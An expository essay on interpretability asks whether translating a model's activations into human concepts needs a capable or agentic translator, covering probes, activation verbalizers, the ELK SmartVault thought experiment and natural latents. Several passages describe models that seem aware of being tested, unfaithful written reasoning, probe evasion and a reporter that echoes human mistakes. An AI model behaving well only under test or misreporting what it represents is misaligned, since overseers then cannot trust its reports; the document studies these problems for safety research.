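# Does translating a model's activations into human concepts require general or agentic capability?

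## What a translator of activations is, and three questions about its capability

A translator of activations is a learned system that takes in the internal state of an AI model and describes in human terms what that state represents. The model being studied is called the subject model, and its activations are the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output. A language model such as Claude or Gemini receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which produces one vector per token. If each vector has *d* entries and the text has *n* tokens, a single layer produces a *d* × *n* table of numbers. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what these numbers represent, and a person can't tell what they represent by looking at them.

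Researchers disagree about how capable a translator has to be. Some think it can be a narrow mapping fitted to labelled examples. Such a translator would be much weaker than the subject model and have no goals, which would make it easier to trust. Others think a translator can convey a superhuman model's concepts faithfully only if it understands about as much as that model does. A translation is faithful if it conveys what the subject model represents and uses, and adds nothing.

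### Why the model's own words may not be enough

Asking a language model what it represents is easy, but its answer may not match what it computes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that determines its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model instead describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but learned to do arithmetic separately, with no such examples to copy.

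The same gap appears in the step-by-step reasoning that newer models write before they answer. It matters more there than in addition, because developers would like to use the written reasoning to see what the model is doing. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier that reads activations with a second language model that reads only the written reasoning, and measured how early each could identify the final answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the classifier could identify it well before the second model could. The mismatch score measures how differently the two accuracies rise over the course of the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1 the score was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS it fell from 0.435 to 0.227, so about half the gap remained on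 the harder set. Written reasoning seems to be most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer.

Safety tests are a more worrying case, because they show little if the model behaves well only because it represents the situation as a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a tool that turns activations into short written descriptions. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the descriptions pointed to awareness of being tested on 26% of problems. The figure was 16% in a separate test of destructive actions during coding, although the model's own text never mentioned the suspicion. It was below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. Nobody can check these measurements directly because, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM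 Activations*, there is no ground truth about what the model believes. They could check only that the measurements changed in the expected direction, and measured awareness did drop when they rewrote test inputs to look more realistic.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) directly compares asking a model about a text with reading its activations. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to name attributes of a text, such as the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. They gave it either the essay or written descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that essay. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model was more accurate with the descriptions. This suggests that its activations hold more information than it reports when asked. However, the system that wrote the descriptions had its own training, and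 some of the advantage may come from that training.

### Probes and activation verbalizers

The simplest translator is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen concept from activations. Take the question whether a user's prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. A linear probe learns a single vector *w* of the same length as an activation, and scores the prompt by the average

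$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top} x_j$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the activation at token *j*. A score above some threshold raises a flag. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built somewhat more elaborate versions for Google's model and found that the best of them did about as well as a full language model prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The saving is so large because the subject model has already computed the activations. Google now runs such probes in Gemini. They are fragile, however: probes that had learned from short prompts did badly on long ones until the authors changed the design, and prompts written to evade detection remain a problem. Nor is the plainest design always enough. In the experiments of Boppana and colleagues, linear probes performed near chance, and only probes that could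 weigh many tokens against one another found the answer.

A probe gives a verdict on one question that someone chose in advance. An activation verbalizer is a translator built from a language model: it takes activations as input and answers or describes in words, so that an investigator can put questions nobody had thought of when the training took place. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, illustrate this with a model that plays the game Taboo. Its developers had trained it to give hints toward a secret word, "tree", and never to use the word itself. The investigator runs this model on a prompt, copies out its activations, and inserts them into a second prompt, which goes to the verbalizer together with a plain question about the secret. The insertion is a simple sum. At each placeholder token the verbalizer has an activation *h* of its own, and the imported vector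 *v* joins it after rescaling to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Across twenty models with different secret words, the verbalizer named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals.

A verbalizer contains a language model, called the decoder, that produces the words. In the work of Karvonen and colleagues and in Anthropic's tool, the decoder starts out as a copy of the model it will read. This is convenient but not necessary. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a shared decoder that reads several subject models, and one version of it has 4 billion parameters. Each subject model gets its own adapter, a small trained module that converts its activations into inputs the decoder can use.

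### The SmartVault

Probes and verbalizers both learn from cases where someone can supply a right answer or at least score an attempt. This becomes a problem when nobody can do either. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the thought experiment that has shaped most later discussion. A building called the SmartVault guards a diamond. It has a camera and a large array of actuators too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates them. One part of that system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the SmartVault carried out those actions. Another part, a search procedure, scores the predicted footage for many candidate sequences by how good it would look to a human judge, then carries out the sequence with the best score.

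Suppose that under one of these sequences a robber will put a screen in front of the camera, showing a picture of the diamond on its pedestal, and steal the diamond. The predicted footage looks perfect. But the predictor could hardly get that footage right without representing the screen somewhere in its activations, since without the screen the camera would record an empty pedestal. So the system contains the fact that the human judge lacks. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a second output head, called the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in words, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter is a translator, and the predictor is its subject model.

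The reporter's job is hard because the predictor and the human may have different ontologies, the sets of concepts and relations they use to represent the world. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" represents each ontology as a Bayes net, a graph in which every node is a variable and the arrows show which variables depend on which. The human's graph has a node for the location of the diamond, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor's graph might instead have one node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever occupies that point.

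This is an ontology mismatch, because the subject model's concepts do not correspond simply to human ones. It is a mild case that a short procedure can repair. The procedure finds the position that contains the diamond, checks which of the human's options covers that position, and sets the human's node to that option. If the diamond is a thousand miles away, the node is set to "Out of the country". In a worse case, a predictor might forecast human affairs from principles about the spread of ideas that never refer to what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, in which the machine's concepts are neither finer nor coarser versions of ours and may not even look like concepts to us. They argue that the translating function could then become very complex. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center calls this mapping between an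 AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty of the whole problem.

The obvious way to train the reporter is to collect episodes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, have them answer questions about each, and fit the reporter to their answers. At least two very different reporters would fit such data perfectly. A direct translator answers from what the subject model represents, by mapping (x, y, z) positions to the human's categories. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. Christiano and colleagues describe these as what the human *should* believe and what the human *would* believe. The two reporters give the same answers on the training episodes, but in the episode with the screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers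 that it is on its pedestal. If the people who label the data make a mistake, training will tend to favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

The human simulator works out answers for itself, much as a person would, where it should have drawn on the predictor, so its answers stop being reliable at about the point where a person's would. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an online post on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), corrects the common misreading that such a reporter is lying or must be trying to please someone. The post concludes that the aim is more to give the reporter the right structure than the right objective.

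### How large, how general, how agentic

Whether a translator must be "as capable" as its subject model is really three questions, and the answers need not agree.

One question is how large the translator must be relative to the subject model, in parameters or computation. The answer depends on what one counts. The Gemini probes are tiny if one counts only what Google added, but they depend on the output of many layers of a very large network. The same is true of the SmartVault reporter. A verbalizer's adapter is also small, but the decoder it works with is a full language model.

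Another question is whether the translator needs general capability, meaning broad knowledge and reasoning across domains rather than skill at one fixed mapping. A larger model isn't necessarily more general. AlphaFold, the neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, could be many times larger and still be unable to answer questions about contract law. The reporter in the (x, y, z) example needs very little information beyond the locations of the vault's walls and the country's borders.

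The last question is about agency. A system is agentic, or consequentialist, if it chooses its outputs or actions by their predicted effects on the world. The SmartVault predictor can be arbitrarily large without meeting this definition, because it only outputs footage. A separate search procedure chooses the actions, and if an engineer removed it, the predictor would still predict but the vault would not act. A system can also be agentic without being large or knowledgeable. A program that plays noughts and crosses can fit on a page, and it is agentic within the game because it tries each legal move, works out how the game would end, and plays the move with the best result. However, Christiano and colleagues take seriously the possibility that training produces a competent consequentialist inside a network that was only meant to predict, so the label "predictor" describes the designers'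 intention and does not guarantee that the network only predicts.

The answers matter because people want a translator when they cannot trust the subject model's own account of what it represents. If the translator has to match the subject in every respect, they cannot trust its account either, and its own activations are just as unreadable. Christiano and colleagues raise a similar worry about using AI assistants to extend human understanding, since the assistants might themselves be "dangerously misaligned". Starting the translator as a copy of its subject, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do, may make this problem worse. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that shared weights, data and training processes can make AI systems' errors more correlated. The warning is about AI systems that carry out alignment research, but the reasoning plausibly also applies to a translator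 and the model it was copied from.

How bad this would be depends on which kind of capability translation needs. Size mostly makes a translator more expensive to run and harder to inspect. Breadth creates a subtler problem, because a translator with broad knowledge can fill gaps in its reading with plausible details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, given a text about a historical dynasty, their tool might name a particular king whom the text never mentions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a design meant to separate what a verbalizer recovers from what the interpreting model already knew. Agency would be the most serious requirement, because an agentic translator could have its own reasons to distort its answers. But a translator without agency would not necessarily be safe, since the human simulator has no goals and still falsely reports that the diamond is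 on its pedestal.

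## The argument that a narrow and weaker translator is enough

The argument for a narrow translator is that reading an answer is an easier job than working it out. Christiano and colleagues supply most of the reasoning, and also counterexamples to it. The argument has four premises:

1. The subject model has already done the hard inference.
2. Looking up a result costs less than deriving it.
3. The translator only has to express concepts that people already have.
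4. People can fit the mapping to labelled examples.

If these hold, the translator can be far weaker than its subject, and it can be a plain fitted function with no goals.

### The smallest translator

A linear probe is about as narrow and weak as a translator can be. In full, it is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *h* is the activation at one layer and one token, *w* is a vector of the same length, *b* is a single number, and *p* is the probability that the concept applies. The probe multiplies each entry of *h* by the matching entry of *w* and adds up the products and *b*. The function σ then squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. For a concept such as "this statement is true", a researcher collects activations on statements labelled true or false, and adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 on the true ones and close to 0 on the false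 ones. A cruder method, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on false statements from the average on true statements and uses the result as *w*.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 8 billion parameters, and its activations have 4,096 entries. A probe on it has 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights plus *b*), or about one for every two million in the model, and needs about four thousand multiplications to give an answer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use a version of this model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and leave out *b* because they first subtract the average activation from every example.

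*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method comes from neuroscience, where researchers had already used linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person's brain represents at a given time. A language model is easier to study because every activation is available exactly. The same work describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that uses activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and, after some preprocessing, tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The classifier's few thousand numbers can't hold much knowledge of the world, so most of the knowledge must come from the model. The classifier can still learn a shortcut, which is one reason researchers also run classifiers on control tasks.

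### Whether the subject has already done the work

In the SmartVault, a direct translator can reuse the predictor's inference about the screen, while a human simulator has to run inference over a human's whole model of the world to answer even one question. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the direct translator's advantage may grow as the predictor gets larger, because the predictor then does more inference that the translator doesn't have to repeat.

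But the predictor only has to compute what affects its predictions. It doesn't need to compute whether the robber feels guilty unless this changes what the camera records, and if it hasn't, a translator can't read the answer from its activations.

Language models show a milder version of the problem. Poulis and colleagues graded statements by how many steps it takes to check them. The simplest state one fact, such as that Paris is in France. Harder ones require counting (exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany) or arithmetic with up to three operations. The researchers trained a separate probe at every layer. The probes were almost perfect on single facts from layer 4 of 32. On arithmetic, and on counting tasks that the model couldn't solve with a shortcut, truth became readable only in much later layers. Probes also transferred worse as the number of steps grew. The researchers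 conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts, and break down when the model has to compute and store intermediate results.

Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the directions the probes found and could improve their transfer to factual tasks. So how much inference a translator can reuse depends partly on what the model was doing when its activations were read.

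Even when the predictor already contains the answer, finding it may take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10<sup>13</sup> nodes, where the translator must examine many of them to answer almost any question. The computation needed to imitate a human depends on the human's model of the world, not the predictor's. If inference in the human's model is easy enough and the predictor is large enough, imitating a human will take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging than their earlier ones, because a dataset with sufficiently hard inference problems might still favour the direct translator.

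A linear probe avoids the growing requirements because the subject model has already gathered the relevant information into one vector. When it hasn't, the probe fails, as linear probes did when Boppana and colleagues used them to look for a model's final answer in its reasoning.

### A small set of concepts

A translator for the SmartVault doesn't have to convey everything the predictor represents. If it can answer whether the diamond is still in the room, a person can reject the plan without understanding how the screen works. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a direct translator should be simpler than a human simulator, because it only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator also needs all the relationships between the concepts. One could even train a separate translator for a single question.

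However, a short answer can take a long calculation. The answer to "How many people are in the room?" is one number, and it would be fairly easy to find in a predictor that represented rigid bodies. The function that finds it gets more complicated if the predictor represents molecules instead, and still more so for atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that the example isn't very realistic, but they see no obvious limit to how complicated the function could become, and at some point it would be simpler to imitate a person.

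How much complexity matters depends on how far the true translation is from linear. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats the translation between a model's ontology and a human's as a linear map. If that were right, complexity would hardly be a problem. A thousand linear probes, one for each concept, would have about 4.1 million parameters in total, or one for every two thousand in Llama-3.1-8B. Current language models learn largely from human writing, which is some reason to expect them to represent human concepts in a form that is easy to read. It's much less clear that a model trained mostly on other data would do the same.

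### From easy cases to hard ones

Reliable labels exist only where people know the answer, so a fitted translator has to generalise from cases people understand to cases they don't. This can go wrong even if the correct translation is linear. Two weight vectors that differ only in directions absent from the training activations give identical answers on all the training data, but may give different answers on other activations.

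*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) normally trained its probes on 1,800 examples. With 4,096-entry activations, that leaves at least 2,296 directions in which the data doesn't constrain the probe. Training methods usually keep the weights small in those directions, which is harmless as long as the hard cases don't vary there in ways that matter. With two or four times as much data, the probes improved slightly on familiar data and less consistently on unfamiliar data. The kind of example may matter more than the number, a conclusion given in the title of *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

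In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether linear probes generalise to hard and untrusted cases. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, a model learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high. They made 96 of these "quirky" models from twelve datasets and eight base models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained the probes on Alice's examples from the easiest quarter of each dataset and tested them on Bob's examples from the hardest quarter, where the model's output is untrustworthy and the problems are harder than any the probes were trained on.

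In Alice's prompts, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe trained on her examples could learn to predict either one. If it learned to predict the output, it would reproduce Bob's errors.

Mallen and colleagues measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a fully reversed ranking gives 0. A probe fitted to Bob's wrong labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and a probe fitted to correct labels in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy examples scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones, recovering 75% of the gap between those two scores. Without the jump in difficulty, the best method recovered 89%. The share recovered also rose with the base model's capability, which is encouraging for using weak probes to read strong models.

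On SciQ, a set of science questions, the best method overall recovered only 40% of the gap, below its average. Probes on middle layers usually followed the truth, but probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. When the researchers produced the quirk by retraining all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, down from 76%.

I would expect real cases to be harder than this.

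Mallen and colleagues could grade the probes only because people can check every answer in these datasets. The models' errors came from a late round of fine-tuning, after the models had already learned a good deal about the right answers. A model whose mistakes and internal representations had developed together might be harder to read. The training labels were all correct, so the experiment can't show whether a probe would copy a labeller's mistakes, as a human simulator does.

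Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements, with limited supervision, generalised reasonably well to logical variants and to question answering. According to Poulis and colleagues, the transfer was strong for the logical variants and weaker for question answering.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some probes failed on negation. A probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" should also work on "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, such probes had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated statements, so they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. These probes mostly relied on a direction that separates true from false in plain statements but reverses when the statement contains "not".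 At layer 7, this direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance, compared with about 0.1 for a direction that ignores negation. By the middle layers, the second direction was relatively stronger, and the probes worked on both kinds of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann had found failures on negation earlier, and because of their critique, the paper prioritizes performance on unfamiliar data over performance on familiar data.

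Something similar happens with numbers. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with a classifier that uses only the wording of a statement, not the model's activations. The probes clearly beat this classifier on some transfers. But when they were trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller than another, their accuracy was 0.07 on Llama-2-13B and 0.55 on Llama-2-70B. The wording classifier scored 0.00. Since 0.07 is far below chance, the 13B probe clearly learned something, but presumably something closer to "the first number is the larger one" than to "this statement is true", because the two are the same on the training data.

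Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used these same "larger than" statements as the easy training set for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B. The hard test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researchers then picked one of the two solutions at random and added a remark that some character agreed with it, added extra punctuation, or changed its tense, none of which affects the maths. Performance fell, especially for the changes most salient to the model. In a test on political statements, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual correctness.

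Adding more datasets of simple statements to the very narrow training set made little difference in preliminary experiments, so the set's narrowness may not be to blame. None of the methods Canavan and colleagues tried was reliable, and combining methods helped only partly. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) likewise argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance.

These failures don't show that probes are too small. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe with correct labels on Bob's own prompts, it recovered about 98% of the gap, so suitable values for its roughly 4,097 parameters existed. The difficulty was finding them from Alice's easy examples. A larger translator wouldn't obviously help, since it would have more ways to fit the same labels.

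### Decoding speech from brain recordings

*Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues, 2026) compares a small decoder of human brain activity with a larger one. The study used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the brain's magnetic field from outside the head. Twenty-seven people listened to stories while 208 sensors recorded. Given three seconds of MEG data, the decoder had to pick the matching audio clip from 1,005 candidates.

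The main decoder has 486,619 parameters and ranked the correct clip first 40.01% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. A version with 7,210,224 parameters, trained and tested on the same data, ranked it first 36.41% of the time. The comparison uses only one training run of each, but accuracy varied by only about 0.34 percentage points across six runs of the main decoder, so the 3.6-point gap probably isn't noise. The larger version may have had too little data for its size, in which case more recordings could change the ranking.

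So a small map can extract a good deal of information from a vastly more complex system, but this one relies on a pretrained speech model, wav2vec 2.0. The decoder converts the brain signal into that model's representation of the audio, not into words. Semenkov and colleagues kept the model fixed and left its parameters out of the count. Because wav2vec 2.0 already provided a useful representation of speech, the decoder only had to match the brain signal to it. Twelve learned dimensions of that representation were enough for almost the same accuracy, 39.95%.

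Choosing among candidates is also much easier than stating what someone heard. With clips of 1.5 seconds and a slightly smaller set of candidates, the decoder was right 14.37% of the time, and with clips of 5 seconds it was right 62.20%. The researchers tested what it relied on by replacing parts of the recordings with other parts from the same person. Silence made the largest difference, followed by loudness. A decoder can therefore often choose correctly by matching the pauses in a recording to the pauses in a clip, and Semenkov and colleagues caution that their accuracy figure doesn't show that the decoder reads out meaning. The same caution applies to an activation translator tested only on multiple-choice questions.

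### Someone has to name the concept

To train a probe, someone has to think of a concept, collect examples where it applies and where it doesn't, and label them correctly. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is meant to work without labels. It takes pairs of contradictory statements and looks for a direction along which their two probabilities add up to one. In experiments by Mallen and colleagues, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy examples, but only 15% when trained on all the examples, as its designers intended. CCS also doesn't determine which end of its direction means "true", so the researchers needed labels to decide. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the further problem of distinguishing what the model knows from what a character it is simulating knows. Even if these problems were solved, a person would still have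 to choose the concept in order to write the contradictory pairs.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect that something was wrong without translating it. They recorded the outputs of truth probes at every layer on Alice's easy examples, then measured how far new examples departed from the usual pattern. This separated Bob's hard examples from Alice's hard examples with an average AUROC of about 0.94, although the detector was built without any examples of Bob's errors. Such an alarm would be useful in the SmartVault, but nobody could learn from it that the diamond was gone. The method also depends on probes for truth, a concept people had already named and labelled.

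A probe trained on human-labelled examples is good enough for many purposes. People know what it means for a diamond to be in a room, and they can label plenty of examples. But they can't label examples of a concept that the subject model uses and people lack. Researchers can train a probe to find a threatened queen in a chess program that beats every human player, because players can label positions where the queen is threatened, but they can't train one this way for an idea that no player has had.

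## The argument that faithful translation needs comparable understanding

The opposing argument starts from the fact that a translator trained on labels can learn only the concepts people already have. A more capable model may use concepts that people lack, and the function that maps its concepts to ours would then get more complex as the model improves. In unlabelled cases, the translator couldn't tell which human concept applies without understanding what the model had understood. If all of this is right, weak translators will fail on the most capable models, which are the ones people most need to check.

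A more complex function needs a larger translator, whereas understanding what the model understood seems closer to general capability. A reader can accept one of these conclusions and reject the other.

### Whether stronger models would use different concepts

Christiano and colleagues describe an attack on the SmartVault that exploits a fact about transistors to corrupt computer memory. The corruption happens under conditions that look harmless to people, for physical reasons they don't understand. People have the concept they care about, which is whether the diamond is in the room, but they lack the concepts that explain how the attack works.

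*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives several reasons to expect models to use more concepts unlike ours as they improve. There may be many workable ways to divide the world into kinds, and people chose theirs partly to suit their own needs and brains. Other concepts may work better for a given task. The true structure of the world may also be very different from how people picture it, in which case more accurate models will move further from that picture. One reason to expect fewer unfamiliar concepts is that they can require too much computation, as quantum mechanics would for the path of a cannonball. But the essay predicts that this will matter less as systems get more capable, and better concepts sometimes reduce the computation needed to solve a problem.

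According to the essay, a system's theoretical concepts are likely to become alien to people, and so are specialised concepts that it invents for its own purposes, as the inventors of chess invented the pawn. Concepts like "dog" may stay familiar, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs reliably than by the features people use. Physicists have replaced their basic concepts since the time of the ancient Greeks, but the concept of a dog has hardly changed.

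This is fairly encouraging for the SmartVault, because "diamond" and "room" are everyday concepts. But it helps only if the system learned those concepts. A predictor that forecasts human affairs without representing anyone's beliefs has no concept of "belief", not even an alien one, so a translator would have to construct it from whatever the predictor does represent.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, try to work out exactly when a concept must carry over from one mind to another. They begin with signs that concepts tend to converge. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the candidate meanings. Engineers have also had some success merging different neural networks, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. The natural abstractions hypothesis is the general idea that basic features of the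 world lead almost any learning system to the same concepts.

In their setup, two agents model the same two observations, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>. Each agent explains them with a latent variable, a quantity that it doesn't observe but uses in its explanation. Call the person's latent Λ<sub>H</sub> and the subject model's latent Λ<sub>S</sub>. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents assign the same probabilities to the observations. They also assume mediation, which means that each agent's latent accounts for all of the dependence between *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>:

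$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The person wants a guarantee that Λ<sub>H</sub> is a function of Λ<sub>S</sub>, whichever latent the subject happens to use. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the person can have this guarantee if and only if Λ<sub>H</sub> also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either observation alone is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda_H = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

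A latent with both properties is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container is approximately a natural latent. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about those of a distant chunk.

By redundancy, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> both carry the information in Λ<sub>H</sub>. By mediation, any information they share must pass through Λ<sub>S</sub>, so Λ<sub>S</sub> must contain Λ<sub>H</sub>. Redundancy is necessary because the subject could use *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as its latent, which trivially satisfies mediation. Λ<sub>S</sub> would then contain Λ<sub>H</sub> only if Λ<sub>H</sub> were a function of *X*<sub>1</sub> alone, and the same reasoning applies to *X*<sub>2</sub>.

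The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Suppose the subject represents the exact bias, and the person has only the coarser concept of which side came up more often in the first batch. Someone who sees only the second batch can usually guess which side that was, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin flip has 1 bit). By the theorem, someone who knows the exact bias can determine the person's concept with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty. The translator here is trivial, because it only has to check whether the bias is above one half.

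So a subject model can use unfamiliar concepts and still contain familiar ones. But natural latents don't always exist. The heights of two sisters are correlated, and their parents' genes explain much of the correlation, but those genes can't be determined from one sister's height. The theorem also doesn't address how hard it is to extract the information a model contains. If a subject stored the temperature in encrypted form, the temperature would still be a function of what it stored, but finding that function without the key might be practically impossible. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents.

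The approximate version also has a weakness that matters for the SmartVault, because it averages errors over all cases. Let *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> be two stretches of footage. Suppose that in one episode out of a thousand a perfect screen hides a theft throughout, and in the other 999 the diamond is on its pedestal. Either stretch then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the diamond's location, so the location easily qualifies as an approximate natural latent. But the theorem allows the subject's latent to leave up to twice as much uncertainty, about 0.023 bits, which is more than there was to begin with. The guarantee would therefore hold even if the subject's latent carried no information about the screen. Two views from behind the screen would be better observations, but a model trained to predict one camera's footage may make no predictions about them.

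### How quickly the translation grows

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an early formal treatment of translation between ontologies. It is about an agent that adopts a new model of the world when its goals are defined in terms of the old one. The proposed translation maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If the old model has *n*<sub>0</sub> states and the new one has *n*<sub>1</sub>, the translation is a table of *n*<sub>0</sub> × *n*<sub>1</sub> numbers. This table should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. Ideally, one could also use either model to simulate the other by translating back and forth.

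Such a table can be enormous even when the translation is easy. Suppose a predictor divides the SmartVault into 1,000 cells, and each cell either contains part of the diamond or doesn't. The predictor then has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible states, or about 10<sup>301</sup>. If the human concept has three values (on the pedestal, elsewhere in the vault, and gone), the table has about 3 × 10<sup>301</sup> entries, far too many for any computer to store. Yet a few lines of code can compute any entry by looping over the cells. The length of a translation depends much more on how regular it is than on how many states it covers.

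Layers of abstraction do make a translation longer. To count the people in a room when the predictor represents only physical fields, the translator has to find atoms in the fields, then molecules among the atoms, rigid bodies among the molecules, and people among the rigid bodies. If *K*<sub>1</sub> to *K*<sub>4</sub> are the lengths of the instructions for these four steps, then, ignoring a small overhead for joining them together,

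$$K(\text{fields} \to \text{people}) \le K_1 + K_2 + K_3 + K_4$$

Each new layer adds a term, but Christiano and colleagues admit that this particular series must stop, because the physical world has finite complexity.

Physics is also a fairly easy case, because atoms follow the same laws everywhere, so instructions for finding molecules don't get longer when the room gets bigger. The messy mismatches that worry Christiano and colleagues most might lack this regularity, and the translator might then need a separate rule for each of thousands of exceptions. They point out that large language models contain some structures people recognise, but many more that are unfamiliar. Some of the unfamiliar structures may have no short explanation, and models may become harder to understand as they surpass people.

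A translation that is short to write down can also take a lot of computation to run. For the predictor with 10<sup>13</sup> nodes, even one operation per node would be about 2.4 billion times the number of operations the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B needs. The translator may not be able to reduce this work by learning in advance where to look. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in an internal language. A fact's place on the list depends on what else the predictor detected and in what order, so the translator has to search for it. The translator also has to be able to read the language.

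However, the predictor also had to compute those 10<sup>13</sup> nodes. A translator that looks at each of them once does no more work than the predictor did, so the cost is large in absolute terms and moderate in relative terms. Christiano relied on this distinction in an online exchange with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher. Demski had objected that if the correct translation can be arbitrarily complex, then the problem can't be solved. Christiano replied that the translator can grow without limit as the subject grows, but that he doesn't think it can grow without limit relative to the subject. He saw some hope for a bound, which one can write as

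$$C_T \le C_U + g(H)$$

Here *C<sub>T</sub>* is the complexity of the translator, *C<sub>U</sub>* is the complexity of the part of the subject that does the relevant computation, and *g*(*H*) depends only on the human's model of the world. The reasoning is presumably that if a fact affects the subject's predictions, some part of the subject already computes it. At worst, the translator could repeat that computation and convert the result into human terms.

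The bound depends on a narrow definition of knowledge, so it covers only translators that report what the subject already uses. Christiano and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact only if some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and this improves the model's predictions. Suppose a predictor represents a 600-digit number that is the product of two primes. The number determines the primes, but if the predictor never uses them, it doesn't know them in this sense. A translator that had to report everything that follows from the subject's representations would have to factor the number, which could take far more computation than the subject uses.

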